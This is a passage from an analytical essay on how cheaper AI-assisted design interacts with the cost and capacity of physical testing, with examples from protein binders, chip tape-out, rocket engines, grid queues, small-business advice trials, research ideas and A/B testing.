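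Many protein designers want binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target, such as a molecule on a cancer cell. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described binders that its general-purpose GPT-6 models had designed by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found signs of binding across five targets, and about 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News.

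A hit rate of 11 per cent is usable for finding binders, although it would be ruinous in Phase III trials. If each design has the same independent chance, a batch of 20 has a 90 per cent chance of containing at least one binder, and a standard 96-well plate should contain about ten. Raising the hit rate to 50 per cent would cut the average number of tests per binder from nine to two, which saves little when each test is cheap.

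Specialised tools can do better on some targets. BindCraft, which Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues described in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025), adjusts a protein until AlphaFold2 predicts that it will bind. Between 10 and 100 per cent of its designs bound, depending on the target. Ding points out that this method can also exploit the predictor's mistakes. When the BindCraft team used the newer AlphaFold3 to screen candidates, a substantial share of those it rated highly did not bind. Predictions are also weaker for the flexible loops that antibodies use to bind their targets, because researchers have measured fewer of them.

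Binding is only the start for a drug. One early question is how tightly the protein binds. When there is much more drug than target, the share of target molecules with drug attached is

C ÷ (C + K)

where C is the concentration of the drug and K is the concentration at which half of the targets are occupied. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, a binder with a K of 1,000 occupies 1 per cent of its targets, while one with a K of 1 occupies 91 per cent. Both might count as hits in a sensitive test.

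A tight binder can still attach to a part of the target that doesn't matter, or to healthy tissue as well. It may clump in storage, disappear from the blood within minutes or provoke an immune reaction. Even if it avoids these problems, blocking the target may not help patients. An antibody designed with AI, such as Generate's asthma drug, must go through the same years of trials as any other.

Negative results can mislead too. A design that shows no sign of binding may still bind weakly, or the cells may have made too little of it or folded it badly. Ding suggests keeping such results, because later measurements can show which explanation is right.

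### Savings from closed loops

Using each result to choose the next experiment should reduce the number of experiments a laboratory needs. A-Lab's software does this by recording which pairs of compounds react and what they produce. If a new recipe starts by forming the same intermediate compounds as an old one, the software can often predict the rest and skip the test. This ruled out up to 80 per cent of the possible recipes for some targets.

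The records also helped A-Lab find better routes. The synthesis of one calcium iron phosphate kept stalling because the ingredients first formed two very stable compounds, which left only 8 meV per atom of energy to drive the final reaction. A-Lab switched to a route that formed a different intermediate compound and left 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent.

However, the 80 per cent is a share of all the recipes the software could have tried, and a human chemist would not have tried them all either. The feedback also contributed less than the headline suggests, because 30 of A-Lab's 36 successes came from recipes based on earlier publications. Learning from its own failures improved the yield for nine targets, including six that the first recipes had not produced at all.

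The reduction in attempts is smaller when a model is compared with chemists. In a 2016 study of reactions in hot, pressurised water, conditions chosen by a model that had learned partly from failed experiments worked 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for those chosen by experienced chemists. This is about 1.12 attempts per success instead of 1.28, or 12 per cent fewer. The chemists' high success rate left little room to improve, so the reduction could be larger on harder problems.

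The total number of experiments can grow even if each problem takes fewer of them. GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots ran 36,000 reactions on one production method, cell-free protein synthesis, far more than a small team would do by hand. The method is one way to make proteins for testing, so a cheaper version makes protein tests cheaper and could encourage more of them.

### Can automation make testing capacity elastic?

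Laboratories can probably expand routine testing by buying more machines. Robots are good at weighing powders, moving liquids, loading furnaces and repeating the same measurement hundreds of times. At A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 310 years to attempt all 380,000 stable crystals predicted by GNoME, but 100 laboratories could do it in just over three. That would be a large investment, but it could be reasonable if even a few of the crystals proved very valuable.

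A-Lab could not attempt all the proposed crystals. It handles samples in open air, so it has to avoid compounds that react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water. Other crystals need rare ingredients, and Tomašev and colleagues add that some battery materials may explode or be highly toxic. People still repair the machines, handle difficult samples and interpret confusing results. Bisht and colleagues argue that AI is poorly equipped to take over such judgements, because chemists seldom write down their practical knowledge and journals publish few failed experiments.

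Automation has also helped more with making materials than with showing that they are useful. Suppose a new battery material takes two weeks to make and identify, then six months to test in working batteries. Robots that made and identified it ten times as fast would shorten the whole process by only about 6 per cent. They could supply many more materials for testing, but testing capacity would then need to expand too.

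Bisht and colleagues cite the US Department of Energy and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency among the funders now backing autonomous AI researchers. OpenAI's work with Ginkgo shows that AI companies also see a use for robotic laboratories. These examples fit the idea that better predictions attract investment in testing, but they do not show how much testing capacity has grown or whether the new laboratories would have opened anyway. A widely cited 2024 study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers of AI's effect on materials scientists cannot help answer these questions, because MIT has disowned it.

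The price of a test will probably fall fastest where one procedure works for thousands of designs, as in protein binding. In those fields, cheaper design could lead people to produce many more designs, because laboratories can test the extra candidates. Laboratories have much less reason to want more designs for crystals that each need a different recipe, or for devices that take months to wear out, until someone can predict which designs will work.

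## Engineering designs, prototypes and construction

Engineers can usually predict how a product will behave better than chemists can predict whether a crystal will form, because engineers know the physics of their parts and choose how to arrange them. They still have to prove that a design works, and then someone has to build it in the quantity or at the size needed. Either step can delay a project. A chip company may spend a year checking a design that a factory can then copy by the million. A power company may wait years to build a solar farm with an ordinary design.

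### How engineers check a chip

A chip begins as code that describes what its circuits should do. The work then goes roughly as follows:

1. Simulation: engineers run the code on ordinary computers with test inputs and check the outputs.
2. Formal verification: software proves that a rule holds for every possible input, for example that two circuits never write to the same memory at once.
3. Emulation: special hardware imitates the chip, fast enough to run real programs on it.
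4. Tape-out: the company sends the finished layout to a factory, which makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing circuits on silicon.
5. Bring-up: engineers test the first chips that come back, known as first silicon.
6. Respin: if necessary, they change the design and the factory makes it again.

Steps 1 to 3, called verification, can take up to 70 per cent of a project's effort, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. It also reports that one set of masks for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars and that each respin delays volume production by months.

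At those prices, extra computing is often worth buying. Suppose a set of masks costs $30 million and another round of simulation costs $1 million. The simulation pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a respin by 3.3 percentage points, even without counting the delay a respin would cause. Expensive physical tests therefore increase the demand for computing in chip design.

The first version of a chip is rarely good enough for production. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 per cent of respondents working on chips reported first-silicon success, meaning the chip did not have to be revised and made again before production. The figure was 14.4 per cent in 2024 and had historically been around 30 per cent, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. About two thirds of projects used to run late. That share rose to 75 per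 cent in the 2024 survey, and most projects were still behind schedule in 2026.

The survey has some weaknesses. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* surveyed 320 people working on conventional chips and 284 working on chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. If all 320 answered the question, 5 per cent is 16 people, and the true rate could be from about 3 to 8 per cent. Many respondents worked on processors and AI chips, which are especially complicated. Siemens also changed how it recruited people in 2024, so the recent fall is better established than the long decline. The company has an interest in the problem because it sells verification software.

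Siemens does not claim to know the cause of the decline. One possibility is that carmakers, internet companies and consumer brands have started designing their own chips without much experience. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline up to 2024 was especially steep among them. Another possibility is that chips now fail in ways that are hard to simulate. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a chip can fail when its firmware, power supply and real workload interact, even if every circuit passes its own checks and software starts up normally in emulation.

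A 5 per cent success rate is less serious for a chip than for a drug, because engineers can find and fix the faults in the first version, which chemists can seldom do with a molecule that fails in Phase II. Chip companies therefore want to manufacture a few corrected versions of one design rather than thousands of rival designs.

AI tools are already common in verification. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* found that 82.8 per cent of respondents used AI beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0 per cent had integrated it broadly. The survey's definition of AI was loose enough to include older machine learning. Respondents used AI mostly to trace the causes of bugs, write tests and measure how much of a design the tests covered. They said these tools made them more productive, but first-silicon success fell over the same period. Chips also became harder to verify, so the tools may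 still have helped.

### Nine months to design a chip, two years to make it in volume

OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for running trained AI models, is an example of what a well-funded team can do with AI. OpenAI (2026) reports that it and its partner Broadcom went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which they believe is a record for an advanced chip of this kind. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, counted about 16 months from the first hiring.

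| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| First hiring | Mid-2024 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 |
| Tests on first silicon | About May to August 2026 |
| Improved second version in the factory | August 2026 |
| First use in data centres (planned) | End of 2026 |
| Most of the production (planned) | Late 2027 |

If the schedule holds, the nine months spent designing OpenAI's Jalapeño chip will be about a quarter of the time from the start of design to volume production. Even if the design had been instant, manufacturing, testing and expansion would still have taken two years. In August 2026, OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems to be running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

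It is uncertain how much AI contributed to the nine-month schedule. In *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI says AI made the fast schedule possible by exploring different ways to build the circuits and shortening the rounds of checking. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman gave a more modest account in an interview described in *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026). He said engineers gave the model components they had already optimised, and it saved weeks by using a lot of computing to search for better settings.

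The search also made some circuits smaller. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI had cut the area of the chip's matrix engines, which do most of the arithmetic in AI models, by 10 per cent, and the area of another type of arithmetic unit by 8 per cent. If those circuits took up half the chip, the saving would be 4 to 5 per cent of the whole. OpenAI used the space for more computing power.

Software can calculate a circuit's area, speed and power use from its layout, so an AI model can try a huge number of versions without manufacturing any of them. Spending on design computing could therefore grow a lot even if the number of chip designs sent for manufacturing stayed the same.

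Physical chips still provided useful information. OpenAI's simulator predicts performance to within 5 per cent of measurements on the hardware, yet the company is making a second version that should do about 25 per cent more work per watt. The first version already worked well, which shows that a respin can improve a working chip as well as fix a faulty one. Some of the 95 per cent of projects without first-silicon success may also have respun chips that already worked.

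### Rocket engines designed in minutes

The Dubai company LEAP 71 designs rocket engines with Noyron, software that turns a specification into a shape ready for 3D printing. Noyron follows physics and engineering rules that people have encoded, so it works differently from a generative AI model. It produces a design in seconds or minutes, according to Aspire Space (2026), a customer developing a reusable rocket.

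| Engine | Thrust | Time to make | Test firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerosene engine | 5 kN | Under two weeks from specification to manufacture | 12-second burn, June 2024 |
| Two methane engines | 20 kN each | Under three weeks from specification to firing | One ran steadily, the other fired once |
| Large methane engine | 200 kN | 289 hours to print | Planned for later in 2026 |

A thrust of 20 kN can lift about two tonnes. *LEAP 71’s AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test* gives the details of the small engine, and Airborne Engineering, which operates the test site, confirmed the firing in *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024).

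At five minutes per design, Noyron could have designed nearly 3,500 more engines while the printer made the large one. LEAP 71 had no use for that many. It test-fired about one new engine a month over 18 months, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*, and chose designs that differed from each other to learn where Noyron's physics was wrong.

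The results from the two 20 kN engines show why testing was still necessary. One had the usual bell-shaped nozzle, reached its intended thrust and burned its fuel with more than 93 per cent efficiency. The other was an aerospike, in which the exhaust flows along a central spike and adjusts to the air pressure as the rocket climbs. This engine reached full pressure but fired only once, because of problems during start-up. LEAP 71 is using the results to improve how its engines start and shut down.

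Printing is also just one step in making an engine. According to 3D ADEPT, one company printed the parts for an earlier aerospike, another removed the loose copper powder, a research institute heat-treated the metal and a university team prepared the engine for the test stand. LEAP 71 fired that engine in December 2024, as one of four engines it tested in four days. This suggests the test stand could handle far more than one engine a month and that making and preparing the engines took longer than testing them.

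Most of the remaining time falls between a successful firing and regular flights. LEAP 71 hopes to fire a 2,000 kN engine by 2029, according to TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 commences two development tracks*, and Aspire plans its first flight for 2030. Prometheus, a conventional European engine, has a similar gap. It first fired in September 2022 and should enter service by 2030, according to the French space agency, CNES.

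### Power projects waiting for the American grid

For many projects, building is harder than proving that the design works. Solar farms, batteries and gas plants are familiar technology, but in the United States a developer can't connect one to the grid until the grid operator has studied its effects. The studies determine what new equipment the grid needs and who will pay for it, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025). Projects going through this process make up the interconnection queue.

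People, not AI, made these plans, and many were speculative. The queue is therefore an example of what can happen when projects are easy to propose but slow to approve and build, not a measure of AI's effect.

About 10,300 projects were waiting to connect to the US grid at the end of 2024, according to KnowledgeLib's *US Interconnection Queue Status (2026)*, which draws on the Berkeley laboratory's figures. Their combined capacity was about 2,300 gigawatts, far more than that of all the country's existing power plants. In the past, only about 13 per cent of the capacity that entered the queues was ever completed. At that rate, about 300 of the 2,300 gigawatts would be built.

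The median time from a connection request to commercial operation rose from under two years for plants completed between 2000 and 2007 to over four years for those completed between 2018 and 2024. The industry association Advanced Energy United (2026) reports a median of 60 months in the queue in 2025, up from 20 months in 2005.

The backlog arose partly because developers could hold a place in the queue with little money at stake (Clean Power Press, 2025). Some requested several connections, planning to build only where the costs turned out to be low. A laboratory can discard its weaker candidates, but grid operators generally had to study requests in order of arrival, whether or not the developer was serious. Withdrawals could also force operators to redo studies, because the remaining projects then had to share the cost of new equipment differently.

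Suppose an operator can study 100 projects a year and receives 300 requests, of which 50 are serious. If the serious requests are spread evenly through the queue, the operator will study about 17 of them. If a deposit deters 200 of the speculative requests, it can study all 50 serious ones. Extra proposals can therefore keep serious ones from being studied when both go through the same testing process and it has no quick way to reject the extra ones.

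Federal regulators adopted a reform along these lines in 2023. Operators now study projects in groups and give priority to those that are ready to build. According to the American Public Power Association, developers withdrew more than 750 gigawatts of requests in 2025, and the Berkeley laboratory thinks the reforms and market conditions may both have contributed. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* reports that queues shrank across the country that year. Shorter queues are an improvement only if the projects that left were unlikely to be built anyway.

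Many projects dropped out of the first group that PJM, the largest American grid operator, studied under the new process. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) reports that 306 projects entered phase 1, 216 entered phase 2 and 130 entered phase 3. The main studies took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days in the three phases, or about 15 months in total.

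Software could shorten the grid studies, because they are largely computer simulations. EnergyNow (2026) reports a vendor's claim that automating them has already saved several regions significant time, but it gives no figure. The developer would still need permits, finance, transformers and often new power lines, which take much longer to build than a simulation takes to run.

### Design's share of the cost of a building

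Ordinary construction also spends most of its money on things other than design. Fees for architects and engineers vary with the type of building, but they often come to around a tenth of the cost. Suppose that design's share of the cost (s) is 0.10, the elasticity of demand for buildings (η) is 1 and the elasticity of supply of construction work (e) is 0.5. With one design per building, the derived-demand formula gives

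elasticity of demand for designs = 0.10 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1 × 0.90) = 0.036

Halving the price of design would then lead to only about 2 per cent more buildings.

Construction also has a poor record of becoming cheaper through better methods. According to official figures, an American construction worker produces less in a year now than in 1970, while output per worker in the whole economy has roughly doubled. Part of the gap may exist because statisticians struggle to measure improvements in the quality of new buildings. Architects moved from drawing boards to computers during those decades, but construction productivity did not recover.

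### Designs that save on building

The calculation above assumes that a better design doesn't change the cost of building, which is often wrong. A design can use less steel, need fewer parts, be quicker to assemble or avoid a feature that would delay the permit.

Suppose a building costs $100 million, of which $10 million is design. Making the design free would save $10 million. Now suppose that doubling the amount of design work would cut the other $90 million by 15 per cent, or $13.5 million. At current prices the extra design would cost $10 million, so the developer would save only $3.5 million overall. If AI halved the price of design, the developer could buy twice as much for the original $10 million and keep the whole $13.5 million. Developers would then want much more design work even if the number of buildings hardly changed. The 15 per cent is invented, though, and the saving may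 be much smaller for a building that engineers have already optimised.

Jalapeño is a measured example of a better design that reduces the need for construction. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI is short of electricity for its data centres, rather than money or floor space, because grid connections usually take longer than making chips or constructing buildings. On three AI models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the systems OpenAI compared it with. At 1.5 times, a data centre whose chips use 100 megawatts could do work that would otherwise need 150 megawatts.

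The comparison somewhat favors the new chip. OpenAI supplied the numbers, although Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests, and the rival chips were from Nvidia's previous generation. OpenAI does not say how much of the gain came from using AI in the design. Much of the gain probably came from how its engineers arranged the chip's memory and network. Still, better design partly replaced a grid connection that could not be bought quickly. OpenAI intends to serve more customers with the power it saves, so its demand for electricity may not fall.

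### Robots in factories and on building sites

Automation could loosen the limit more directly by making production cheaper. Robots have welded and painted cars for decades, because a production line brings the same part to the same place thousands of times. Industrial 3D printers can also make complicated shapes without assembly. A machine with ten lasers built Aspire's large engine as a single metre-tall piece of metal, and succeeded on the first attempt.

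Building sites suit robots less well. The ground, weather and layout differ from one site to the next, and the machines have to move around the building as it goes up. Contractors have robots that can lay blocks, mark out floors, drill ceilings or print concrete walls, but each usually does one job, and people do most of the others. If laying blocks is 8 per cent of the cost of a house and a robot halves that cost, the house becomes 4 per cent cheaper.

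Factories can avoid some of these problems by making large sections of a building indoors and sending them to the site. This works best when many buildings are alike. A factory needs only one design to make 1,000 identical houses, so cheaper construction could reduce the number of designs people want. But the builder would have more reason to improve that one design, because saving $1,000 per house would save $1 million across all 1,000.

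## Business plans and research ideas put into practice

The physical test of a business plan, and of many research ideas, is to carry it out on a small scale, which uses up money, customers and time. For example, a shopkeeper finds out whether a price cut is profitable by cutting the price.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested whether having plenty of business ideas makes small businesses more profitable. In 2023 they recruited 640 Kenyan owners of businesses such as poultry farms, fast-food stalls and cybercafés. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. Most made between $15 and $340 a month.

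Half of the owners, chosen at random, got free use of an AI adviser on WhatsApp. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The other half got a standard business guide, which only one owner later mentioned using. Otis and colleagues then surveyed both groups about revenue and profit four times over two months, and 97 per cent of the owners responded every time.

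On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on a combined index of revenue and profit (the main estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.06 to 0.16). But owners whose businesses performed above the median before the trial did about 15 per cent better with the adviser, while those below the median did about 8 per cent worse. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, puts the loss at nearly 10 per cent. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain, because the interval for the gain just includes zero.

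Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, about 24 suggestions each on average, but they used it differently. Among weaker businesses, about 51 per cent of owners with the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, compared with 39 per cent of those without it. Such changes can easily lose money. If a shop buys an item for $8 and sells it for $10, a 10 per cent price cut halves its profit on each sale, so it has to sell twice as many to make the same total profit.

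Stronger owners tended to pick ideas that suited their own business. One cybercafé owner started renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

If this explanation is right, the weaker owners had plenty of designs but no good way to rank them, so another 24 suggestions would not have helped. The explanation is less certain than the trial's main results. It comes from an exploratory analysis of what owners wrote, and in an earlier draft Otis and colleagues proposed instead that weaker owners asked for help with harder problems. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and four in five owners had never used generative AI before. A newer adviser with access to a shop's accounts might make more of the choices itself.

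Further trials should help settle this. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson et al., 2026) describes a trial of an AI mentor in Kampala, and *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera et al., 2026) describes a trial with a final survey planned for 2027.

### When AI also does the work

A newer trial had much better results. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Kim, Kim and Koning studied 515 high-growth startups. Koning had also worked on the Kenyan trial. This time every firm got access to leading AI models and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended general workshops on entrepreneurship.

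The firms with case studies found 44 per cent more uses for AI and completed 12 per cent more tasks. They were 18 per cent more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They wanted 39.5 per cent less outside investment, but their demand for staff did not change.

These firms used AI to carry out their plans as well as to devise them. One startup hired no technical staff but built a system that classified work, checked it against regulations and priced bids. The startup went from no revenue to $40,000, with four paying customers, during the ten-week programme.

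This is some of the best evidence that AI can loosen the limit set by capital. If every startup needed 39.5 per cent less money, the same investment fund could back about 65 per cent more of them. But the largest revenue gains went to the top tenth of firms, so a typical startup gained much less than the average. Both groups already had AI, so the trial measured the effect of the case studies rather than the effect of having AI. Ten weeks is also too short to show whether the customers will stay.

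### Research ideas before and after execution

Judging a research idea on paper is hard even for experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured this difficulty in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by paying researchers to carry ideas out. In an earlier study, experts had rated AI-generated ideas for research on language models above ideas from human experts. For the new study, 43 researchers were each randomly assigned one of these ideas, without being told whether it came from AI (24 ideas) or a person (19 ideas). They spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the results, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

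The table shows the average scores out of ten.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures, which shows that the AI ideas had looked better than they were. Their final scores were also lower than those of the human ideas, but the study had too few projects to rule out chance as the cause of that difference.

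One reason for the fall is that reviewers of a proposal often assume the idea will work. One reviewer wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that the method might be ineffective. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed weak comparisons and heavy computing requirements that reviewers of the proposals had mostly missed.

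Some AI ideas were also impractical. Six of them called for human judges, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. A plan to recruit native speakers of several languages had been a large part of one idea's appeal. Leaving out all six ideas did not change the main result.

The way the AI system chose its ideas may have contributed too. It wrote 4,000 rough ideas on each topic and ran a tournament to pick the best, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). A tournament of that size favours ideas that look better than they are, for the same reason that the top-scoring molecules in a huge library include many scoring errors.

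Researchers can seldom measure how well expert opinion predicts results, because people usually carry out only the ideas they like. Si and colleagues assigned ideas to people at random, so they could compare each idea's scores before and after it was carried out. The correlation was weak in most cases, and moderately negative for the excitement scores of AI ideas. The last estimate is noisy, because with 24 ideas a true correlation of zero could easily produce an estimate anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4. The final scores are also opinions, although better-informed ones.

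The researchers earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, so trying out one idea cost about $2,700, excluding computing costs. At that rate, trying out all 4,000 rough ideas on a single topic would cost nearly $11 million.

The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the size of the gap is out of date. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* still relied on these results in October 2026, and *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares AI ideas with those in published papers instead of testing them in experiments. In 2025, Si and colleagues thought coding agents were too unreliable to run the experiments, but agents have since rebuilt most of a commercial video game. AI can now do much of the testing for research done entirely in software. The results may also not apply outside the study's narrow subject, new ways of prompting language models.

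### Online experiments and the supply of users

Companies with large websites can test ideas far more cheaply. In an A/B test, a company shows some users the current version of a page and others a changed one, then compares what they do. Large companies run tens of thousands of these tests a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026).

Most of the tested changes do not help. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) collected estimates of how often a tested change truly improved what the company cared about. They also calculated what share of apparent successes would be false alarms, which depends on the test's power (its chance of detecting a real improvement).

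| Company or product | Changes that help | False alarms among apparent successes, 80% power | 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% | 20% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% | 42% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22% | 53% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% | 59% |

The companies count successes in different ways, so the figures are rough. Staff presumably thought most of these changes were worth trying, but between two thirds and nine tenths of them did not help. If experienced teams with good data predict this badly, an AI model's prediction about a new feature is unlikely to replace the test.

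Even these cheap tests need enough visitors to detect an improvement. Kohavi and colleagues use the sample-size formula for clinical trials, with its constant rounded up from 15.7 to 16. Under this formula, detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many users. On a site where 3.7 per cent of visitors buy something, detecting a 10 per cent improvement in that rate takes about 41,600 visitors per version, or 83,000 in all. A site with a million visitors a month can run 12 such tests a month, or more if the same visitors can take part in several tests at once, while a site with 1,000 visitors a month would need about seven years for a single test.

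A small business in Kenya would need years to test a long list of suggestions. If a restaurant's daily takings have a standard deviation of 30 per cent of their average, detecting a 10 per cent improvement takes about 144 days with the change and 144 without it. Testing 24 suggestions one after another would take about 19 years, so the owner has to rely on judgement. This may be why judgement mattered so much in the Kenyan trial.

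### Many small tests or a few large ones

A company with a limited number of users can test a few changes thoroughly or many changes roughly. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that the better choice depends on whether most of the gains come from ordinary improvements or from rare, unpredictable large ones. A small test will miss an ordinary improvement but can reveal a very large one. A few large tests are therefore best if the distribution of gains has a fairly thin tail, and many small tests are best if the tail is very fat.

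A rough calculation of where the trade-off shifts assumes that a company divides N users equally among k changes and that the benefits follow a Pareto distribution with exponent β, where a lower β means a fatter tail.

1. Each test gets N ÷ k users, so the smallest improvement it can detect is proportional to √(k ÷ N).
2. The chance that a change is at least that good, multiplied by its typical size, gives the expected gain per test. This is proportional to (N ÷ k)^((β − 1)/2).
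3. Multiplying by k tests gives a total gain proportional to k^((3 − β)/2) for a fixed number of users.

Testing more changes on the same users raises the total gain if β is below 3 and lowers it if β is above 3. For example, testing four times as many changes doubles the gain when β is 2 and halves it when β is 4.

The same calculation implies that when β is between 1 and 3, a company that weighs the total gain against the cost of each change has an elasticity of demand for designs of 2 ÷ (β − 1), which is above 1. With β = 2, halving the cost of thinking up and building a change leads the company to test four times as many changes and spend twice as much on them, a Jevons paradox that occurs even though the company has no more users than before.

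A website can divide its users into smaller and smaller groups, but a drug company cannot do this with patients, partly because a drug for long-term use may need safety data from 1,500 people.

The calculation only works up to a point, because real improvements are limited in size. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test, with about 80 visitors per version, in which a new page appeared to raise conversions, the share of visitors who do what the site wants, by 337 per cent. They had been involved in tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking, Amazon and Microsoft and had never seen a gain nearly that large, so they concluded it was probably a false alarm. If a test is so small that its statistical power falls below 10 per cent, an apparently significant result mistakes harm for benefit, or the reverse, almost half the time. A company that runs many small tests should therefore repeat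 the promising ones on more users, which uses up some of the capacity it saved.

### Whether more businesses are starting

If cheap plans were enough to create businesses, official figures should show more new businesses. In September 2026, Americans filed 534,947 applications for the tax number that a new business uses, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026). The bureau expects 29,022 of these (5.4 per cent) to become businesses with a payroll within a year. The average since 2005 has been 10.2 per cent, according to Finder.

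The U.S. Census Bureau reported 535,041 business applications for November 2025, almost the same as the earlier figure, but expected 31,434 of them to lead to businesses with employees, about 8 per cent fewer than before. This comparison is shaky because the bureau revises its figures every year and the projections are forecasts. Applications also surged in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI cannot explain most of the long-run rise.

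The share of employers can fall without more plans failing, because AI may let some owners do work they would once have hired someone to do. An application also shows only intent, and many of these businesses may never sell anything.

The evidence for an effect of AI is clearer for startups. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared American markets (each an industry in one state) before and after the release of ChatGPT. In markets where workers did more tasks that AI could do, the number of startups formed rose by 6 per cent. But the startups were smaller, and total employment in these markets hardly changed.

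Venture capital firms that had invested more in the exposed markets also made 7 per cent more investments, but their average first investment was 12 per cent smaller. Combining these figures suggests that they spent about 6 per cent less in total, though Gupta and colleagues could not distinguish the change in total spending from zero. The investors seem to have spread roughly the same capital over more firms, much as a website might spread its users over more tests. That makes sense if a few firms produce most of the returns.

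Among startups founded between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT, those more exposed to AI became 20 per cent more likely to reach the top quarter for sales and 21 per cent more likely to receive venture funding. These firms already had products and often customers when the technology arrived, so their success does not show that newer startups will sell as much. New firms that use similar tools to offer similar products may also take sales from one another, since lower startup costs do not give customers more to spend.

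Nobody can yet know how many of the new startups will survive, since a firm founded in 2025 will not have a five-year record until 2030. Cloud computing is a discouraging precedent. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2018 study which found that investors backed more startups once Amazon Web Services let them rent computing power instead of buying machines, but that the startups' long-term performance weakened. Gupta and colleagues expect startups using generative AI to do better because it keeps lowering labour costs after launch.
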